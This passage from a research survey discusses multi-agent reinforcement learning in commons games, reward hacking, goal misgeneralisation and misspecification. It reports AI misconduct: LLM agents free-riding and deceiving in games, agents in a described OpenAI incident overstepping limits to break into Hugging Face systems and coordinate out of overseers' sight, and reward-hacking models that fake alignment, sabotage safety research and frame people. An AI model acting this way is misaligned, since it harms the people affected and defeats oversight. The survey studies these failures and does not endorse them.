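Claude's lead came only partly from restraint. It earned 0.84 points per apple, compared with 0.73 for GPT-6-Sol, because it more often waited for the best-paying stage of ripeness. Dividing total points by points per apple suggests that each Claude agent ate about 16 apples and each GPT-6-Sol agent about 14. Better timing therefore contributed about as much to the lead as the larger harvest.

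Claude's restraint also faded with experience. Its orchards lasted longest in the second trial and died sooner in later ones. From the third trial on, nearly all its agents had concluded that the others would strip the patches. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do". The rivals were copies of the same model, many of which were reaching the same conclusion. The model's weights did not change between trials, but the agents' behavior shifted in the direction that training on individual reward would have pushed it.

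In the river-cleaning version, most teams drifted towards free-riding. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents see only their own apple rewards, so they may credit a good harvest to their own picking and overlook the cleaning that made it possible. Some agents' notes suggest the choice was more deliberate. One agent wrote that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting", so it evidently knew that the cleaning mattered. In one GPT-6-Luna team, an agent ate 39 apples without entering the river, while a teammate cleared 49 cells of waste and ate none.

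Guo and colleagues then put five different models in one team. In the river game, where one agent can clean the river for everyone, Claude kept cleaning after two of the others had almost stopped. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude team, but Claude earned far less than it had in that team. In the orchard, where one agent can't stop the other four from eating, Claude soon stopped holding back, and the trees died as quickly as they did for the weaker models. These results rest on three maps per game, so small differences between models mean little.

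### Larger groups and imitation

In larger groups, competition can spread selfish behaviour even when nobody trains the models. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies for several games, including one about a shared stock. They prompted the models for strategies that served either the group or the agent itself, and the models then turned these strategies into code.

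In the shared-stock game, each of n players can take either 1/(2n) or 1/n of the stock. The stock fully regrows if everyone takes the smaller share, but is permanently depleted if everyone takes the larger one. Starting from a full stock, a single player taking the larger share reduces the next round's stock by 16% in a group of four but only 0.8% in a group of 64, although that player still doubles its own take.

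Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude chosen by anyone earning more than they did. In the larger groups, selfish strategies took over and the total payoff was low. Copying higher earners works much like rewarding each agent for its own payoff, because in both cases a strategy spreads when it earns more for its user, even if everyone else loses.

### One score or several

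More informative feedback can help models design good group behaviour. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write a program that controlled all ten agents in a game. Each model received feedback on its program's performance and revised the program three times. In one condition, the feedback was only the average return per agent, while in the other it also included efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, with a short definition of each.

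The games were Clean Up and Gathering. In Gathering, agents collect apples that return every 25 steps, so they can't destroy the supply. The extra measures made almost no difference there. In Clean Up, Gemini's efficiency rose from 1.79 to 2.75 and Claude's from 1.14 to 1.37, and equality improved for both.

Gallego's explanation is that different mistakes can produce the same average return but need opposite remedies. A team with too few cleaners gets few apples because the river is dirty, while a team with too many wastes effort on cleaning. Low sustainability indicates too few cleaners, and low equality indicates too many. Given these extra measures, the models wrote programs that adjusted the number of cleaners to the amount of pollution, whereas with the average return alone they tended to assign fixed roles.

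Both conditions already used a group score, so this is not a comparison between selfish and shared rewards. Efficiency is just the average return on a different scale, so any new information came from the other three measures. The evidence is modest, with three runs per condition and overlapping ranges for Gemini in Clean Up. Good values on these measures also don't guarantee good behaviour. In a separate test, Gallego prompted another model to look for ways to cheat, and it found some that raised both the reward and the social measures.

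### Training models to beat competitors

In all these games, the harm falls on other players, but when companies train models to win customers or votes, much of it can fall on the audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained small Qwen and Llama models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning message. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of both messages.

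El and Zou used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Harm measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
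| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled. The paper's abstract reports this as a 188.6% rise, which is correct but doesn't show how rare disinformation was at first. For sales and elections, the abstract also combines figures from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but deceptive marketing rose only 5.7% in the run with the 6.3-point gain.

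Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and harm that El and Zou examined, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which contained less disinformation after training. Qwen's sales pitches also fit poorly with the claim that winning drives the harm, because misrepresentation rose while sales barely changed. Since El and Zou compare the trained models with untrained ones, some of the increase may come from further training of any kind. Training a third group on randomly chosen messages would help separate that effect from the effect of training to win.

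Bargaining is a closer parallel to the orchard because the agents' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model became more deceptive when it learned to maximise its own gains, although the reward had no term for deception and the training penalised drifting far from the original model. When buyer and seller trained together, they settled into a one-sided outcome that destroyed much of the value available to them.

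*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), by contrast, found no statistically clear change in deception after 50 steps of reinforcement learning. Fifty steps may have been too few, since the agent facing GPT-5 nano began to exploit its opponent only after about 150.

A reward for winning can also fail to teach a model how to win. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models on games such as Werewolf, in which players have secret roles and try to mislead or unmask one another. When the only reward was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the average reward in Werewolf peaked at about 0.88 but ended near 0.38. Training worked better when the reward targeted a specific skill. In Avalon, a similar game, one model's accuracy at identifying players' teams rose from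 about 55% to 78%.

The likely reason is the difficulty of credit assignment. A win depends on dozens of statements and votes by several players, and the agent learns the result only at the end. Piche and colleagues' games give rewards every round, so a greedy request is rewarded quickly. Training on an agent's own payoff seems most likely to produce selfishness where selfish acts bring quick, visible rewards, as eating an apple does.

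### When the group's reward is the risk

A team reward removes the conflict between the agents that share it, but it leaves out effects on anyone outside the team. It might also teach agents to give up their own results for one another, including when their developers want them to work separately.

People began to discuss this possibility after an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. During tests on difficult cybersecurity tasks, OpenAI's models exceeded their permitted limits and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to work independently, but *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Axios, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found one another on a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some sacrificed their own runs to help the others. METR (2026), which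 evaluates AI models, published an independent report after two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

If each agent had learned only from its own score, training should have made such sacrifices rarer. One hypothesis, from an online forum, is that OpenAI had trained the model in groups that shared a reward. Suppose, for example, that five agents each have a 10% chance of solving their own task. If one gives up and shares what it has found, the other four each have a 20% chance. The agent's own expected score falls from 0.1 to 0, but the group's rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If each agent's reward were the group's total, training would favour the sacrifice. Under reward exchange, it would do so whenever s is below 0.5, which includes the level of about 0.3 at which Willis and colleagues' seven agents restored their orchard.

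The hypothesis also assumes that the habit carried over to tests in which agents no longer shared a reward. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) partly supports this assumption. It describes rare cases during training in which agents found ways to work together without any tools for doing so, and OpenAI believes this behaviour began as a generalisation from multi-agent training. But agents can learn to communicate without sharing a reward, so these cases do not establish that a team reward caused the sacrifices.

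Individual gain could also explain why the agents cooperated, since the message board let them keep notes, build on one another's discoveries and pool computing power. But it would not explain why some gave up their own scores. The model may also have learned to follow instructions from other agents, perhaps by working as an assistant to a coordinating agent. It might then abandon its own task simply because another agent asked it to.

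If a shared reward caused the sacrifices, they should depend on how much an agent expects the group to gain, whereas if obedience caused them, they should depend on who is asking and how insistently. OpenAI's account contains signs of both. One agent reasoned that helping a peer would not benefit its own task but might benefit the collective, while others adopted goals that their peers had passed on to them.

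To test the hypothesis, researchers could train two sets of agent groups from the same model, with the same tasks and means of communication, rewarding agents in one set for their individual results and agents in the other for their group's total. They could then score every agent separately and count how often agents give up a task they could probably have solved, when a peer asks for help and when nobody does.

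## Is selfish harvesting a case of goal misspecification?

Whether selfish harvesting counts as goal misspecification, a gap between the training reward and the designer's objective, depends on whose objective the reward is supposed to express. A single designer who wants the orchard to last could blame a bare orchard on such a gap. But suppose each agent works for a different person who wants apples. Every agent then has the reward its owner would choose, and the agents still strip the trees.

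### Four explanations for a poor harvest

| Explanation | What goes wrong | Orchard example |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified reward | The reward leaves out or distorts something the designer wants | The designer wants ripe apples, but unripe ones earn just as much |
| Reward hacking | The agent scores well through a gap in the reward and does badly by the designer's standard | The designer pays for a late average harvest time, and each agent eats one apple at the last step |
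| Goal misgeneralisation | The reward is right, but the agent learns a goal that fits it only in training | A lone agent trains in very short episodes, where taking everything is best, and then strips the trees in a long one |
| Conflict of interests | Each reward is right for its owner, and the group still loses | Seven owners each send an agent to pick apples in the same orchard |

Misspecification is a fault in the reward, and it may do no harm if the agent never finds the fault. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, illustrates the harmful case with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and so lost his food, water and daughter. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that an AI can both receive an imperfect goal and generalise badly from it.

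### When a reward can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare policies by their average return, J. A proxy reward (the one used in training) and a true reward are hackable if they rank some pair of policies, π and π′, in opposite orders:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

An agent that switches from π to π′ then scores better in training and does worse by the true standard.

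If the true reward is the group's harvest, rewarding each agent for its own apples meets this definition. If one of seven agents takes an apple and this prevents three future apples that the group would have shared equally, the agent gains 0.57 apples on net, while the group loses 2. A team reward doesn't meet the definition, because it ranks policies in the same order as the group's total harvest.

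Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean three rooms, each worth 1 to its owner. Suppose the robot earns 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. Its reward never contradicts the owner's ranking as long as its only choice is which rooms to clean. But if it earns a reward only for the attic, the reward does contradict that ranking, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two.

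Even the first reward fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing averages 0.5 in training and is worth 0.5 to the owner. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen scores 0 in training but is worth 1. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in finite environments, two rewards that never contradict each other over all policies, including random ones, must rank those policies identically unless one of the rewards values them all equally.

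By this standard nearly every practical reward is hackable, including some that work well. Willis and colleagues restored their orchard by letting each of seven agents keep 0.29 of its own reward. An agent with that weight still gains about 0.08 by taking an apple when this reduces the group's future harvest by 1.5 apples, a net loss to the group of 0.5. Skalse and colleagues warn that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked, so calling a reward hackable does little to explain why an orchard collapses.

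*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what people usually mean. The proxy must first correlate with the true reward while the agent follows some base policy. In the form that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives, the proxy is then hackable if

J_true(best policy for the proxy) < J_true(base policy)

The 2017 commons game looks like a perfect example of goal misspecification. If twelve agents move at random and eat apples independently and equally often, the correlation between one agent's reward and the group's total is 1/√12, or about 0.29. After training on their own rewards, the agents collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random.

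But the definition describes one learner optimising one proxy, and here twelve learners each optimised a different one. A single agent could not have emptied that map. If only one agent had trained while the other eleven kept wandering, the total harvest might well have risen. The collapse came from all twelve agents improving together, which the definition doesn't cover.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

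*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always at the end of a video game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level, even though the reward had always been for collecting the coin.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call such a failure goal misgeneralisation when the agent behaves well in training, keeps its abilities in the new setting, and acts there as if it were pursuing some other goal. The agent need not represent that goal anywhere in its network. When they repeated the coin experiment, agents trained with more varied coin positions went for the coin.

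They also built a game, Tree Gridworld, that is very close to an orchard with one agent. The agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops. At most ten trees stand at once, and with n trees left, the chance that a new one appears at each step is

max(0.000001, 0.3 · log(1 + n)/log(11))

That is about 0.22 with five trees, 0.09 with one tree, and 0.000001 with none. The game never resets, so any damage the agent does continues to affect it.

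At first the agent moved at random and the map was usually full of trees. As it learned to chop, its reward rose, and then it cut down every tree in most of the 256 copies of the game it was playing. It then got almost no reward for a long time. Eventually the agent learned to leave the trees alone when few remained, and kept about six to nine standing. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum chance of regrowth to zero, the trees never came back.

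The curve has the same shape as the one from the twelve-agent commons game, with early plenty, collapse and recovery. But here there were no other agents to compete with or shoot, and the reward was correctly specified. So an agent can ruin a renewable resource without any misspecification or conflict of interests.

Shah and colleagues explain the collapse as goal misgeneralisation. Until the agent's reward peaked, getting better at chopping had always increased it, so the agent's experience was consistent with both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". But the agent may not have learned yet that chopping too fast reduces later reward. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, an agent is capable of a task only if a little extra training would be enough for it to do the task well. This agent took a long time to recover, so it may not have been capable of chopping sustainably.

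Another of their games supports the orchard example in the table. Agents had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. Some agents trained in 25-step episodes, where monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, these agents kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, so they ate fewer apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

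The course project's baseline agents, which emptied the orchard when regrowth slowed, are a possible case from Commons Harvest itself. To confirm this, researchers would need to show that the agents could learn restraint with little further training. If the agents could, the remedy would be to vary the regrowth rate during training and leave the reward unchanged.

### Correct objectives, bad totals

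*Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives* (Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) uses a road network to show how sensible objectives can conflict. Four drivers travel from S to E, through either A or B. The roads from S to A and from B to E take ten minutes times the number of cars using them. The roads from A to E and from S to B always take 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

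Now the city adds a road from A to B that takes no time. The first driver to use it arrives in 20 + 30 = 50 minutes and saves 15, while the two drivers on the B route each lose 10 minutes. The choice is selfish in the same sense as stripping a patch, since the driver gains less than the others lose. But every driver saves time by taking the new road, whatever the others do. Once all four take it, each trip lasts 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, and a driver who went back to an old route would need 85.

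This is Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down. Kwon and colleagues stress that neither reward hacking nor poor driving causes the slowdown, since each car has the right objective for its passenger and pursues it well.

Economists measure such losses with the price of anarchy, which divides the total cost when everyone acts selfishly by the lowest possible total. For the four drivers it is 320/260, or about 1.23. For a harvest, it is the best possible total divided by the selfish one. The *SocialJax* results suggest a price of anarchy of about six for the open orchard, since agents with a team reward earned about six times as much as selfish ones. This estimate is rough because training doesn't guarantee that the selfish agents reached an equilibrium or that the team-reward agents found the best possible harvest.

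### Two positions, tested on the orchard

On one view, the designer wants the group to do well, so a reward for each agent's own apples is a bad proxy and selfish harvesting is misspecification. The remedy is to write a better reward. On the other view, the agents serve different people and nothing is misspecified, so the remedy is rules between the agents, such as quotas, fences or contracts. Kwon and colleagues lean towards the second view for traffic. They note that giving every car the city's average travel time as its objective is no solution, because passengers want to shorten their own trips.

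The price of anarchy measures the loss but doesn't identify who made a mistake, so it can't determine whether selfish harvesting is a case of goal misspecification. The experiments in Commons Harvest are more helpful.

Much of the evidence fits the misspecification view. In nearly all the experiments, one team of researchers writes every reward, and no agent harvests apples for an outside owner. If the team wants a high total harvest, it can get one by changing only the reward.

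But the same reward, +1 per apple, produced careful harvesting under different access to the trees, both when an agent was alone in the orchard and when one agent could keep its rivals out of a territory. A defender of the misspecification view can answer that whether a reward is correct depends on the setting. An agent's reward of one point per apple matches the group's harvest when the agent is alone, but not when it is one of twelve.

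Two findings don't fully fit either view. First, discounting can lead an agent to take an extra apple even when this reduces its own total harvest. The training objective is then wrong even for the agent's owner, which contradicts the view that nothing is misspecified.

The other finding is that *SocialJax* agents did better by holding back as long as all the others did. The owners then have no conflict over the outcome, because they would all prefer a well-kept orchard and none could gain by spoiling it. Their problem is reaching that outcome when everyone is already grabbing fruit.

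A practical way to choose between the positions is to ask what an owner would change after the trees die. Somebody who owned all seven agents would change their rewards. An owner of just one would instead want a rule that bound everybody, because making that agent more generous would only leave apples for the other six. Perolat and colleagues set out to model independent users of a common resource, so the conflict view suits their experiment better than the misspecification view, which suits cases such as a company running a fleet of harvesting robots.

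Sharing rewards is a possible remedy on both views, but Kwon and colleagues proved that it can't produce every outcome. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose a number between 0 (full defection) and 1, with these losses:

loss of agent 1 = x₁² + (x₂ − 1)²
loss of agent 2 = x₂² + (x₁ − 1)²

Selfish agents both choose 0 and lose 1 each. If they share losses equally, both choose 0.5 and lose only 0.5 each. But if agents can only pass losses to one another, their choices are always on the same side of 0.5. A designer who wanted one agent to choose 0.8 and the other 0.2 would also have to let the agents cancel part of the losses.

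The orchard may require such an unequal arrangement, since Willis and colleagues' seven agents together never collected as much as one agent alone. It is unclear how far the proof applies to the orchard, because agents that shared rewards in Clean Up did settle into unequal roles.

### Rewarding a means as if it were the end

Designers often reward progress towards a goal as well as the goal itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly this can go, using an environment with three states:

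1. In the common state the reward is 0. An agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small chance ε at each step.
2. The means has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
3. The end has a large reward, M. The agent then returns to the common state.

An agent that always moves on spends an average of 1/ε steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. Its average reward per step is

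(M − 1)/(1/ε + 2)

With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, this is 19/102, or 0.19. An agent that stays at the means averages −1, the worst possible result.

Now let the designer pay a small reward b at the means in place of the −1. Staying there earns b at every step, while moving on earns (M + b)/(1/ε + 2). Staying is better if

b > εM/(1 + ε)

With the same numbers, the threshold is 0.198, about a hundredth of the reward for the end.

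| Policy | True average reward | Average if the means pays 0.2 | Average if the means pays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.19 | 0.198 | 0.21 |
| Stay at the means | −1 | 0.2 | 1 |

A more capable learner would only find the bad policy more reliably. Marklund and colleagues proved that mixing even a small fixed share of a state's future value into its reward leads to this worst result when M is large enough and ε small enough. They name two features that make an environment vulnerable: the agent can't often return to high-reward states, and it can linger in states that are useful but unrewarding in themselves.

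A bonus for apples in view also rewards a means to an end, since seeing an apple is a step towards eating it. An agent can look at an apple at every step but can eat it only once each time it grows. Even a small bonus can therefore make looking more rewarding than eating, as in the calculation for the Farmer bonus.

The comparison has limits. Marklund and colleagues' agent loses a point at every step it stays at the means, whereas an agent that watches an apple at least leaves the tree alive. In a shared orchard, a rival may also eat the apple and end the watching. Most importantly, too large a bonus would leave the trees full and unharvested, but the Farmers left their trees bare. The result also does not explain selfish harvesting under the plain reward, which agents receive for eating apples and not for a step towards eating them.

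The same error can occur when a program learns its reward from people's choices. Players of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* must climb a ladder on the way to a key, so people prefer clips in which the character climbs. A program that treats those preferences as a measure of immediate reward learns to assign reward to the ladder itself, and Marklund and colleagues cite an agent that stopped on the top rung and stayed there. Caftory and colleagues compared complete episodes, which avoids this source of error because no future reward remains when an episode ends.

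### Failures that need several agents

Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, lists five ways in which the actions of others can lead an agent to harm its own results. One of the two that describe the orchard well is accidental steering, in which agents together push a system past a limit that none would reach alone. Manheim's example is overfishing, where each group sees only its local catch while the combined catch shrinks the whole stock. If an orchard can replace 60 apples in 100 steps, seven agents that each take 10 in that time will shrink it, although any one of them alone would not.

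In a coordination failure, agents clash even though their goals are compatible, and may waste effort fighting over a resource they could have used. Agents that keep firing beams at one another in a healthy orchard are an example.

In the other three types, an opponent can exploit weak points in another agent's model of the world, feed that agent false or selected information, or take control of that agent's reward or outputs. For example, a neighbour gives false information when it lies about its average reward to collect a larger payment.

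Manheim quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who described cases where an AI exploits a flawed goal as "errors in specifying the objective, period". That description is hard to extend to groups of agents, because accidental steering can happen even when they all have the same goal. An agent that observes only a small part of the map can't tell how much the others are taking. Better information may help such agents more than a new reward would.

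### Does a flawed reward change other behaviour?

AI safety researchers worry about flawed rewards partly because the damage may spread beyond the task. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported on models that learned to cheat in the company's own coding environments. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), those models also pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) adds that this happened in only some of the evaluations.

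Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with the openly available model Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and hints about how to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run. They then measured misbehaviour in situations unrelated to coding tests. In one, the model works at a trading firm that will expand its use of AI if another human manager breaks the rules, and the model has the chance to frame a manager.

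Across five training runs, misbehaviour rose as the model learned to cheat. The cheating models ended with misbehaviour scores between 0.25 and 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Runs that never learned to cheat did not show this rise. When the instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable in this case, it still cheated, but its other behaviour stayed close to that of models that had never cheated. So whether cheating leads to other misbehaviour seems to depend on how the model interprets cheating, and not just on the reward for it.

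A further experiment supports this. Jose and Stastny first trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find faults. The model then described cheating favourably, even when challenged, but after the same coding training it misbehaved more than before, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55. Other invented documents linked cheating with judging actions by their consequences, a connection the model did not already make. The model trained on these documents did judge actions this way more often after learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny suggest that the original link between cheating and bad character comes from the vast amount of text in the model's earlier training, and that their documents were too few to break it.

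Results from other groups are mixed. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) worked with open models at the UK AI Security Institute and found no measurable benefit from telling the model that cheating was acceptable. In a discussion of the post, one of the researchers agreed that low rates of misbehaviour and wide error bars made this result hard to interpret. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes models that showed no broader misbehaviour, but they rarely succeeded in cheating, so the test was weak.

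The narrower claim, that cheating on one task leads to cheating on others, has more support:

- *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models trained on mild cheating went on to cheat in ways that required serious harm and evading oversight.
- In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a trace of cheating in the examples that a model first copied was enough to bring out cheating during later reinforcement learning, even in models that otherwise resisted it.
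- EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Models in the GPT-OSS family carried cheating over to new problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

Given that last difference, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) goes too far when it calls reward hacking "highly generalizable" without naming a model family.

The task also matters. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models to win simulated users' approval. Half the users wanted to hear something harmful, such as encouragement to start smoking. A model could also please these users safely, for example with a warmer tone. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated these users than the others.

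| Task | Correlation between model size and harm |
|---|---|
| Acting as a life coach | −0.84 |
| Giving general advice | +0.81 |
| Discussing politics | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer as life coaches and more harmful in the other two roles. Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to features of the task, such as the role the model played and how openly the prompt revealed a user's weakness. They measured harm only within each task, so they didn't test whether it spreads to other tasks. They did find that the same kind of flawed reward can have opposite effects in different settings, much as rewarding an agent for its own apples has opposite effects with one agent and with twelve.

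### What orchard agents lack

None of this gives much reason to expect that a small network trained to strip an orchard will misbehave elsewhere. Its weights start out random and it is never trained on text, so it has no learned association between taking the last apple and lying, blackmail or sabotage. If Jose and Stastny are right that pretraining on text supplies this association, the orchard agent lacks what makes the behaviour spread.

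An orchard agent's misbehaviour could also hardly spread to other kinds. The agent sees only coloured squares and has eight actions, which let it eat, move or fire but not deceive a user or undermine a safety test. When it eats an apple, it does exactly what its reward is meant to encourage, whereas the coding models cheated by passing tests without solving the problems.

Agents could still carry a greedy habit from one game to a similar one. Researchers could train one set of agents to strip the orchard and another to preserve it, then give both sets the same short training in Clean Up and compare how much they clean. A difference would show that the agents had transferred a habit, which is much less than a change of character.

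Language models trained on their own payoff are a closer comparison, because their training text describes greed and betrayal and they can act on those ideas outside the game. A fair test would run Jose and Stastny's evaluations on models trained on their own payoff and on models trained on the sum of both players' payoffs. The result could depend on the instructions. If the model is instructed to earn as many points as it can, greedy play is permitted, and the experiment in which permission stopped misbehaviour from spreading suggests that the model's behaviour outside the game would change little. If the model is instructed to be fair but the reward favours greed, wider misbehaviour seems more likely.
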